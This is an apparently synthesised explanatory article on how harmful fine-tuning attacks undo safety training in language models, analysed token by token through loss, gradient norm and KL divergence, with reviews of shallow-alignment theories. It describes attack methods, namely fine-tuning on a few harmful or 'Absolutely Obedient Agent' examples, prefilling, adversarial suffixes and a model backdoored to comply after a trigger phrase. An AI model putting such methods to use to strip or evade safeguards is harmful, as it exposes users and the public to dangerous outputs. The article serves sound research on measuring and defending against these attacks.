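# How Fine-Tuning Attacks Change a Safety-Trained Language Model, Token by Token

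## What is a fine-tuning attack, and what can be measured token by token?

Companies that release chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Further training of an existing model, called fine-tuning, can undo this. Anyone able to fine-tune the model on a small set of example requests and answers can change how it responds, and if the examples show harmful answers, most of the refusals disappear. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning or a fine-tuning attack when the data includes harmful answers or someone has designed it to remove refusals. The better-known jailbreak is a cleverly worded prompt. According to *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a jailbreak interferes only while the model is in use, whereas a fine-tuning attack changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces.

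A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so researchers can measure where in the answer a fine-tuning attack changes the model's behavior. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that the attack mostly affects the opening tokens, and later studies have retested and refined that claim. The claim rests on a few quantities that anyone with the model's weights can compute.

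### How a model writes, and how training changes it

Tokens are words or parts of words. At each step, the model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) uses the example "Thanks for all the", after which "fish" and every other word each get a probability. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token therefore becomes input for all the later ones, so if an answer begins "Sure, here is", the probabilities for the rest of the answer depend on those words.

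Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, the probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor per position:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it to imitate good example answers, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the kinds of answer that people prefer more probable. This process includes safety training, after which the model usually begins its answer to a harmful request with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", called the refusal prefix. For such requests, safety training makes first tokens like "Sure" less probable and first tokens like "I" more probable.

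Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model and a dataset $D$ of requests paired with answers. Standard supervised fine-tuning (standard SFT) looks for weights that make those answers probable:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. In general, cross-entropy compares two distributions over the whole vocabulary. Here the correct distribution puts 1 on the token that actually comes next and 0 on the rest, so the loss reduces to minus the log probability of that token, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) show. The software computes the loss on a batch of examples, then makes a small change to the weights to reduce it. One such update is a gradient step, and one pass through the dataset is an epoch. The loss has no term for keeping old behaviour, so refusals survive only if the new data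 happens not to disturb them.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only by uploading data to OpenAI, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. They used three kinds of data. The first was 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was 10 handwritten examples containing nothing a content filter would flag. Half of these told the model that it was now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and half answered innocent requests (a pasta recipe, a joke about cats) with the same obliging opening each time. The third was Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions, used to represent customers with no bad intent.

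The table shows the share of harmful test requests for which a judge model gave the response the worst possible score, before and after fine-tuning. The starting values differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's request.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
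| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama-2 took five gradient steps on 10 examples, whereas safety tuning uses thousands or millions of examples. The attack left general ability mostly intact. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, down from 8.00. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes to the model". In 2023 this was a guess based on the small number of steps, and researchers measured the changes at each token position later.

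Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets did much less damage than the attacks, but a rise from 0.3% to 16.1% still matters to a company that thought it was only teaching a model to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning attacks matter most to firms that sell fine-tuning as a service. A 2024 policy brief by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, presented the 2023 results to lawmakers and warned that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The brief refers to the 2023 study as "our recent paper", so it is not independent confirmation. It named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to. The customer may also be a victim. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that fine-tunes a model for a schoolchildren's tutoring app and trusts the original model's safety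 to carry over. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still treats open fine-tuning interfaces as an inherent security risk.

Obvious countermeasures helped only partly. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of their answers, and as far as the team could tell, the fine-tuning service's own screening flagged none. Mixing 100 refusal examples in with the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model can also miss the attack. The team trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when three nonsense words followed them, and its rate was 4.2% without the words and 63.3% with them.

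In the setting that *Antibody* (2026) describes, the provider has the advantage of controlling every part of the training, while the customer supplies the data, an unknown percentage of which is harmful by design or by accident. The provider can therefore replace the loss function, which is the idea behind constrained SFT, the objective that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024. If the weights are downloadable, the provider loses this advantage, because an attacker can use the ordinary loss.

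### Three measures at each position

The training loss is a sum over positions, so one can take it apart and look at each term. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with three quantities. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary has three words: "I", "Sure" and "Step". At the first position of the answer to a harmful request, the aligned model gives them probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. After some harmful fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. (The numbers are invented.)

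**Per-token loss** is the term for one position:

$$\ell_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the training answer begins with "Sure", the loss at position 1 is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ for the aligned model and $-\ln 0.50 = 0.69$ after fine-tuning. If the training answer had begun with "I", the aligned model's loss would have been only 0.02, so there would have been almost nothing to learn at that position.

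**Gradient norm** measures how hard that term pulls on the weights:

$$g_t = \left\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\rVert_2$$

The gradient is a vector that lists, for every weight, how fast the log probability changes as that weight changes, and the norm is the vector's length. A model has billions of weights, but the last step of the calculation is easy to do by hand. The model turns raw scores, one per vocabulary item, into probabilities, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores is the vector of probabilities minus 1 at the training token. For "Sure" this gives $(0.98, -0.99, 0.01)$, with length 1.39. For "I" it gives $(-0.02, 0.01, 0.01)$, with length 0.02. A surprising token therefore produces a much larger score gradient than an expected one. The loss has no upper limit as a token becomes less probable, while the length of the score gradient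 never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, and the full norm also depends on how the scores respond to the weights. The norm also leaves out the gradient's direction, which matters because small gradients at a hundred later positions can add up if they all point the same way.

**KL divergence** compares two models' next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$D_t = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

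With the fine-tuned model first and the aligned model second, the example comes to

$$0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.98} + 0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.01} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.01} = -0.32 + 1.96 + 1.02 = 2.66$$

Identical distributions give 0. Two that nearly agree, such as $(0.65, 0.25, 0.10)$ and $(0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$, give about 0.008. The value depends on which distribution comes first. The main example gives 2.66 with the fine-tuned model first and 1.48 with the aligned model first. Qi and colleagues put the fine-tuned model first when they study fine-tuning attacks. This version grows especially large where the fine-tuned model often picks tokens that had almost no probability under the aligned model.

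### Fixed answers and sampled answers

All three formulas contain $y_{<t}$, the answer up to that point, and somebody has to decide where that text comes from.

One option is to score a finished answer. At each position, the software gives the model the answer's actual earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have written, and records the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. This is called teacher forcing, and standard SFT computes its loss the same way. The other option is to sample an answer from the model first, then compare the two models at each token of that text.

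In their 2024 analysis of a fine-tuning attack, Qi and colleagues used both fixed text and text generated by the model. They computed loss and gradient norm on the fixed answers in the 100 harmful training examples, and KL divergence on the fine-tuned model's own answers to a separate set of harmful requests. Elsewhere in the paper, they compare aligned models with base models by computing KL divergence on fixed harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the KL curves from the two analyses can look alike but describe different situations.

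In a fixed answer that begins "Step 1: Gather", the first nine tokens are compliance that the aligned model would almost never have produced. If the model then gives the tenth harmful token a high probability, it tends to continue once an answer has got that far. Only sampling can show how often an answer gets that far.

Measuring KL divergence on sampled answers can miss harmful changes. If a fine-tuned model still opens nearly every answer with "I cannot", its samples are refusals. The aligned model also gives those tokens high probability, so the KL divergence stays low at every position, even if fine-tuning has made harmful continuations far more likely in answers that don't open with a refusal. Samples also change during training, so the curves after two and six gradient steps are measured on different texts. The advantage of sampling is that the per-token KL divergence, summed over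 positions and averaged over samples, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over entire answers. This holds exactly only when the samples follow the fine-tuned model's own probabilities. The default settings in the 2024 paper (temperature 0.9, top-p 0.6) favour likely tokens, which makes the sum an approximation.

### Scoring safety

None of the three measures shows whether an answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues built a test set for that in 2023, later named HEx-PHI. It has 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The categories include malware, fraud, physical harm and privacy violations, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which many people might not consider as harmful as malware.

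The model under test answers each request, and GPT-4 judges the answer. GPT-4 receives the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, then writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means the model declined or changed the subject. A 5 means it did exactly what the user wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that score 5. It excludes answers that score 4, which contain clearly prohibited content but do not quite deliver what the user asked for.

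To check GPT-4's scores, four of the 2023 paper's authors scored 400 answers themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4 on the full scale was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.539, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When they reduced the scale to harmful or harmless, with the cut at 3, kappa rose to a respectable 0.792. ASR puts the cut at 5, so the 0.792 does not apply directly to it.

The same paper shows how much the measured rate of harmful answers depends on the judge. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on 100 harmful examples, the GPT-4 judge rated 91.8% of the answers as harmful, and a simple search for refusal phrases put the figure at 90.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3%, because it looks for toxic or explicit language, and malware instructions can contain neither. After training on Alpaca, which did milder damage, the phrase search gave 44.6% and GPT-4 gave 31.8%, a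 much wider gap than before.

The choice of test set also affects the measured ASR. In the 2024 paper, an attack that only varies the sampling settings succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 54.9% of cases on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on another set, MaliciousInstruct. The ASR for the untouched Llama-2 model rose from 0.3% in the main 2023 attack experiment to 1.5% in 2024, after the team had switched to a newer version of GPT-4 as judge and to random sampling instead of always taking the most likely token. Later studies use further test sets and judges, so ASRs from different papers are not directly comparable. It is safer to compare models that one team tested in the same way. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) use only unambiguously harmful questions, for example about chemical or nuclear weapons, and find that attacks succeed less often than on existing sets. *GuidedBench*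 replaces the general scoring guide with a separate list for each of its 200 questions of what a successful harmful answer would have to contain.

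## Why does safety training mostly affect the first few tokens?

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's probabilities mainly at the first few positions of the answer, just enough to start a basic refusal. A deeply aligned model could still refuse after starting a harmful answer. To show that alignment is shallow even in models that nobody has attacked, they first compared two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT, with their base models.

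### A refusal prefix does most of the work

When these models refuse, they nearly always start with the same words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test whether the opening affects what follows, Qi and colleagues took the base models, forced the answer to begin with a refusal prefix, and let the model write the rest. The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the same measure as ASR but without an attack.

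| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

None of the five prefixes tested left a base model with a harmfulness rate above 16.4%. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0% with or without a prefix. The aligned Gemma scored 2.1% without a prefix, and the base Gemma did slightly better than that when its responses had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

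Base models learn this from ordinary text, where people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what was asked. "I apologize" alone works less well, perhaps because people can apologize for a delay and then help. A developer could get most of a chat model's visible safety by making a handful of tokens more probable. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but not that safety training works this way. A low harmfulness rate also doesn't show that the model refuses sensibly, since irrelevant answers count as harmless too.

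Comparing each aligned model with its base model along the fixed harmful answers shows where real training changed its predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later on. The aligned model's predictions differ from the base model's mainly at the start of a harmful answer and are largely similar after that.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. On HEx-PHI requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the early positions to about 0.5 at the later ones.

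Some of this divergence is unrelated to safety. The same training that teaches a model to refuse also teaches it to answer questions, format lists and sound polite, and KL divergence includes all of these differences. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Lin and colleagues had already shown that differences between aligned and base models fade in general as the text gets longer. Part of the decline may therefore come from chat training as a whole.

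A behavioural test ties the pattern more closely to safety. Qi and colleagues gave the aligned models the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer and sampled the rest. As $k$ grew, the ASR rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. This is a prefilling attack, and it works on any model whose user can write the start of the answer. Two other attacks fit the same explanation, because the attacker only has to change the opening. In an adversarial suffix attack, a program searches for a string to append to the request, usually one that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable. In the other, the attacker samples many answers under different settings until one doesn't start with a refusal.

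### Training rarely includes a harmful answer already under way

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what models encounter during safety training. In supervised training, the model imitates answers written by people. People don't naturally write half a burglary guide and then refuse to continue, so the examples contain refusals at the start of an answer and none in the middle.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fix this, because the model can learn only from answers it produces itself. Suppose that after some training, a model begins a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts (an invented figure). Of 10,000 sampled answers, about 10 are harmful and can be penalized. The other 9,990 begin with a refusal and score well. As refusal openings become more likely, harmful ones become even rarer, so the model has fewer chances to learn what to do at position 20 of a harmful answer.

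The team offered this argument about what the data lacks "at the high level", without an experiment that isolates either half of it. If the argument is right, adding examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals should make the alignment deeper. When the team trained on such examples, the divergence at later positions did increase.

### Does the loss weaken at later positions?

Missing data doesn't fully explain why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. A refusal in the training set may run to hundreds of tokens, and standard SFT gives each one equal weight in the loss, so we might expect training to change the later positions too.

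Bach and colleagues attribute safety training's uneven effect across tokens to the form of the loss. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer) all use log probabilities summed over positions. The researchers argue that early positions get a stronger training signal, for two reasons. First, a late token depends on more earlier text, so its gradient weakens as it passes through more complicated attention computations, which the model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Second, an early token is part of the context for every later token, so the computations at early positions receive gradient from more loss terms than those near the end. Safety training therefore changes the early positions substantially but only partly trains the later ones, which the researchers call incomplete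 learning.

They add that deviations at early positions build up. Write $\epsilon_i$ for the KL divergence between aligned and base model at position $i$, and $h_i$ for the model's internal state there. Their cumulative error at position $t$ is

$$\text{Error}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \epsilon_i \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_i} \right\rVert_2$$

The formula weights each early deviation by its influence on the later token. "Error" is an odd label, though, because the divergence $\epsilon_i$ is large at the first positions where safety training succeeded in changing the model. The formula therefore assigns more error to a model that has learned to refuse than to one that safety training left unchanged.

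The main argument also has gaps. Bach and colleagues define the gradient norm at each position, but they don't prove how it changes along the answer, and they measure probabilities rather than gradients. The point about context concerns how much gradient the early computations receive from all later loss terms, whereas the main argument is about how large a gradient each term produces. Pretraining also uses the same kind of loss on far longer texts, yet base models write good late tokens. Perhaps the huge amount of pretraining data makes up for a weak signal, but someone would have to show how weak it is.

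As evidence for incomplete learning, they counted base-favored tokens, which are vocabulary items that the base model gives more probability than the aligned model does. After harmful requests with a prefix designed to get past the refusal, they counted 45 at the first positions and 35 from about position 15 on. After ordinary instructions, the counts were 30 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting. One analysis compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned model of the earlier Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

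I would not rely on these counts to judge whether training is unfinished, because whenever two probability distributions differ, some tokens must be more probable under one and some under the other.

 Such tokens would exist after complete training too, and the count was highest where training had changed the model most.

In a second, more informative experiment, Bach and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' raw scores at each token and lowered the score of each token the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between them. This exaggerates whatever safety training had changed. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a prefilling attack that fixes the first four tokens of the answer. The attack's success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by only a point or two. The intervention could act only from the fifth token onwards, and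 it would have changed nothing if the two models had agreed exactly at those positions. Safety training had therefore evidently had some effect at the later positions, but not enough to stop the attack on its own.

### Does the base model already know how a refusal goes on?

Lyu and colleagues start from how predictable the rest of a refusal is. A base model that has read "I cannot fulfill your" already expects "request", so training on that token has almost nothing to correct. They call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency: a model that has started down one path tends to continue along it. Formally, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is nearly certain of every token in the training answer:

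$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

They assume this holds for the refusals and harmful answers used in safety training, then show that the late tokens can hardly change the model.

The model computes its next-token probabilities $p$ from raw scores $z$. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of $p$ with respect to $z$. Its entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere, so they are all close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The Frobenius norm of $A$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For three tokens with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the norm is 0.03. For probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, it is 0.45. In general, if one token has probability at least $1-\epsilon$, for small $\epsilon > 0$, then $\lVert A \rVert_F^2 < 2\epsilon$.

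The weights $\theta$ affect the probabilities only through the scores. If the derivative of the scores with respect to the weights never exceeds some constant $C$, the chain rule gives

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \rVert_F \le \lVert A \rVert_F \, \lVert \nabla_\theta z \rVert_F < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. In standard SFT, one late token therefore contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ to the gradient. The DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers, times a bounded factor, so the same limit applies to each late token in either answer.

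That covers the first gradient step. Theorem 2.1 extends the result to $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Each step makes the model slightly less certain at the late positions, and the shortfall grows as follows:

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\,\eta\lVert\nabla L(\theta_k)\rVert + \frac{B}{2}\,\eta^2\lVert\nabla L(\theta_k)\rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $B$ is a limit on the second derivative of the probabilities. If the loss gradient never exceeds $G$, and if

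$$\eta \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \varepsilon_2} - \sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha K G}, \qquad \alpha = \max\left\{\frac{C}{\sqrt 2}, \sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\right\}$$

then after $K$ steps the probabilities at every late position are still within $\varepsilon_2$ of the base model's. Safety training has then left the late positions nearly untouched, as the definition of shallow alignment requires.

The proof is sound given its assumptions, but real models are far from meeting them. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, give to each next token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and rightly point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, which usually offers many ways to say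 the same thing. But at that level the bound excludes nothing. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it limits one late token's contribution to $2C$, while the score gradient of any token has length at most $\sqrt 2$, which already limits the contribution to $1.41C$.

For standard SFT, using the score gradient directly gives a better bound. Its length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, so the gradient for a token with probability 0.5 is at most half as long as the largest possible gradient. This supports the intuition, but several hundred late tokens could still outweigh five early ones if the late tokens' gradients point the same way.

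The condition on the learning rate also matters because it limits how far the weights may move in total. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon_2 = 0.01$, the permitted distance is $0.1/\alpha$ if the base model's starting probability is close to 1, but only about $0.007/\alpha$ if it is 0.5. A long training run could easily exceed that.

The definition also doesn't require $t_c$ to be small. Any finite answer satisfies it trivially if $t_c$ lies beyond the last token. The evidence that the change happens within the first few tokens comes from the measured probabilities, not from the theorem. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds at the early positions, and prove only that the late ones don't change.

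In the SFT case, the theorem's argument about small gradients needs only the training answers, which are refusals, but the KL curves of Qi and colleagues come from harmful answers. To conclude that safety training leaves the late positions of a harmful answer unchanged, one also has to assume that the base model is nearly certain how a harmful answer continues. Lyu and colleagues do assume this, and again support it with probabilities near 0.5.

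### Where the theories agree and where they part

In both theories, late positions contribute little to the training signal, so the aligned model stays close to its base model there. Both theories apply to DPO as well as supervised training, which would explain why changing the training method has not by itself removed the problem.

Bach and colleagues attribute a token's weak signal to its position in the answer, while Lyu and colleagues attribute it to how well the base model predicts the token. A surprising token at position 100 should therefore have a weak gradient under the first account and a strong one under the second. A refusal that begins in the middle of a harmful answer starts with such a token. Training on these examples increased the divergence at later tokens, which favours the second account. This evidence isn't decisive, because a weak signal can still have an effect if training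 repeats it often enough.

Predictability also fits well with Qi and colleagues' original explanation. Training on ordinary refusals teaches the model little at late positions because the base model can already finish them, and the data lacks the examples that would teach it more there.

The theory above covers the step from base model to aligned model. A fine-tuning attack starts from the aligned model's weights and usually trains on harmful answers. The theory carries over only if the aligned model assigns low probability to the opening of a harmful answer but predicts the rest well. Shallow alignment makes this likely, because the model's predictions at later positions still resemble the base model's. But Theorem 2.1 starts from the base model and doesn't establish this, so whether fine-tuning attacks follow the same pattern has to be measured.

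### A product of the training method

A measurement in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that not every safety-trained model has shallow alignment, which would mean that writing one token at a time doesn't by itself cause it. *SAVeR²* trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer, to use that reasoning to judge whether a request is malicious.

Training begins with supervised examples for 100 harmful prompts. In each example, the reasoning assesses the request, identifies the malicious intent and justifies that judgement, and the answer refuses and suggests something safer. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a second language model, GPT-4o, grades each response on four points: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful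 advice. The training also includes mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, and removes the part of each safety update that would directly conflict with learning those tasks.

Sun and colleagues then computed the average KL divergence from the starting model at each token position. The divergence was high on safety data, including at later positions, but low throughout on general data, so the training had not pushed the model away from its starting point everywhere.

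Lyu and colleagues' theory offers a plausible reason. The starting model can easily continue a standard refusal after the first few words, but in a long assessment of somebody's intentions, it might have written something else at many points. The model therefore has more to learn at position 200 of an assessment, and the rewards depend on the whole text, not just on a refusal at the start. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

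Their curves are also not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The starting model was already a reasoning model rather than a pure text predictor, so the divergence leaves out most of the general chat training that the Llama and Gemma comparisons include. The value at each position averages only the answers long enough to reach it, so a few long answers can determine the far end of the curve. Sun and colleagues also do not specify whether the answers they scored were harmful or safe. Divergence along a harmful answer is evidence about whether the model would turn back once it had started to comply, but high divergence along a safe answer shows only that the model has learned a new way of reasoning about requests.

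Some behavioural evidence supports this. The trained model resisted GCG, an adversarial suffix attack that promotes a compliant opening, 96% of the time, compared with 84% to 89% for three other safety-trained reasoning models. The method's developers ran both this test and the KL analysis, so the result needs an independent check. Still, this result and the effect of recovery examples on older chat models suggest that shallow alignment is the usual outcome of training on stock refusals, and that different training text can change that outcome.

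## Which positions change most during harmful fine-tuning?

Safety training usually changes a model most at the start of its answers. To see whether a fine-tuning attack undoes this training in the same place, Qi and colleagues repeated the 2023 attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful requests and harmful answers. They used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 64 examples, and measured the ASR on HEx-PHI after every second gradient step.

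| Gradient steps | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

At this batch size, six steps amount to three or four passes through the 100 examples. After 25 passes of the same attack, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 88.9%, so nearly all of the increase came in the first six steps.

The change inside the model was probably more gradual than the jump from 22.4% to 76.4% in two steps. The team sampled answers with top-p at 0.6, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In the invented three-word example, fine-tuning cut the probability of "I" from 0.98 to 0.20 and left "Sure" and "Step" with 0.80 between them. The sampler would always begin with "I" before the training and never afterwards. A fairly steady change in the probabilities can therefore change how an answer begins within a step or two.

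### Loss, gradient and divergence by position

Qi and colleagues measured the loss and the gradient norm at each token position in the 100 training answers. Before any fine-tuning, both were much higher at the first few positions than at later ones. This is because the aligned model assigns high probability to a refusal, while the training answers start by complying. Given the first few tokens of a compliant answer, the model predicts the rest fairly well.

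Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence on different text, the fine-tuned model's own answers to HEx-PHI requests. It rose within a few gradient steps, and much more at early positions than at later ones. They argue that the surprising first tokens produce large gradients, which quickly change the model's predictions for those tokens. In their account, little is left to stop the harmful answer once the refusal prefix is gone.

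They make this claim more firmly in the published paper than in the preprint. In the 2024 preprint, they argued that shallow alignment "is likely also an underlying driver" of fine-tuning attacks. In the version published at ICLR 2025, they dropped "likely" and changed "we argue" to "we find", although both versions base the claim on the same per-position analysis.

The low KL divergence at later positions mostly reflects how similarly the two models continue harmful answers. By the sixth step most of the sampled answers are harmful, so at position 20 both models are usually predicting the next token after 19 tokens of a harmful answer. A shallowly aligned model tends to continue such an answer much as the fine-tuned model does, which keeps the divergence low. The curve gives little information about how fine-tuning changed the model's predictions on other text, such as a refusal already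 under way, because the fine-tuned model hardly ever writes one.

### A ten-token opening worked by hand

An invented example shows how much a single position can matter. Suppose that a harmful answer begins with ten particular tokens. The aligned model gives the first one a probability of 0.001 and each of the next nine a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. The per-token losses are

$$-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$$

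The first token accounts for 88% of the total loss over the ten. The probability that the model writes the whole opening is

$$0.001 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.0004$$

If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.9 and changes nothing else, this becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.35$$

The opening is now 900 times as likely. If the first token's probability had stayed the same and the other nine tokens had become certain, the opening's probability would have risen only to 0.001, or 2.6 times its original value.

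The gradient is also largest at the first token when training starts. If the aligned model gives nearly all the remaining probability at position 1 to "I", the gradient with respect to the raw scores has a length of about 1.41 there, compared with at most 0.14 at each of the other nine positions. This difference disappears once training has raised the first token's probability to 0.9.

The example follows only one exact wording, but a real model can begin a harmful answer in many ways, and their combined probability matters more than that of any one wording. A value of 0.9 is also high for the later tokens, since Lyu and colleagues measured averages near 0.5 in base models. With 0.5 at each of those nine positions, the probability of the opening would rise from about 2 in a million to about 2 in a thousand, which is still a factor of 900.

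More importantly, the example changes one position and holds the others fixed. All positions share the same weights, so a gradient step caused by the first token also affects the model's predictions at other positions. Even after ten harmful tokens, the model may still refuse or write something too vague for the judge to give it a 5.

### What happens to the refusal words

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities moved, but not which words became more or less likely. To examine the words, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on two datasets, each time with only ten examples and five passes. One dataset contained harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other was the "obedient agent" set from the 2023 experiments. The researchers then compared the raw scores for the first token of the answer to harmful requests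 before and after training, and averaged the changes.

| First token | After harmful examples | After "obedient agent" examples |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| "1" | +12.9 | not among the listed tokens |
| "Of" | not among the listed tokens | +8.6 |

Because probabilities depend exponentially on raw scores, these changes mean that after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the typical odds of starting with "1" rather than "I" rose by a factor of $e^{12.9+14.9}$, or about a trillion. Many harmful answers are numbered lists of steps, which explains why "1" gained so much.

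The attack can succeed without making "I" improbable as the first word, as a test in *GradShield* (2026), which proposes a filter for harmful training examples, shows. Every harmful training answer in the test began with "I can help with this", so it shared its first word with a refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning still raised the ASR from 4% to 100%. The important choice had presumably moved to the second word, where "can" competes with "cannot". This result fits a claim about the first few tokens but not one about the first token alone.

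In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal words while fine-tuning a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They mixed harmful examples into GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After each pass through the data, they tested the model on harmful requests from a separate test set, JailbreakBench. They measured how many answers were safe and how much probability the model gave to its safety tokens, which are vocabulary items that the aligned model gives much more probability than its base model does. Both measures fell steadily together.

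They also plotted the safety tokens' average raw scores at the first four positions of the answer. Under the ordinary loss, these scores fell quickly at all four positions and stayed far below their starting values. This agrees with the Llama-2 results, but the plot ends at position 4, so it cannot show whether later positions changed less.

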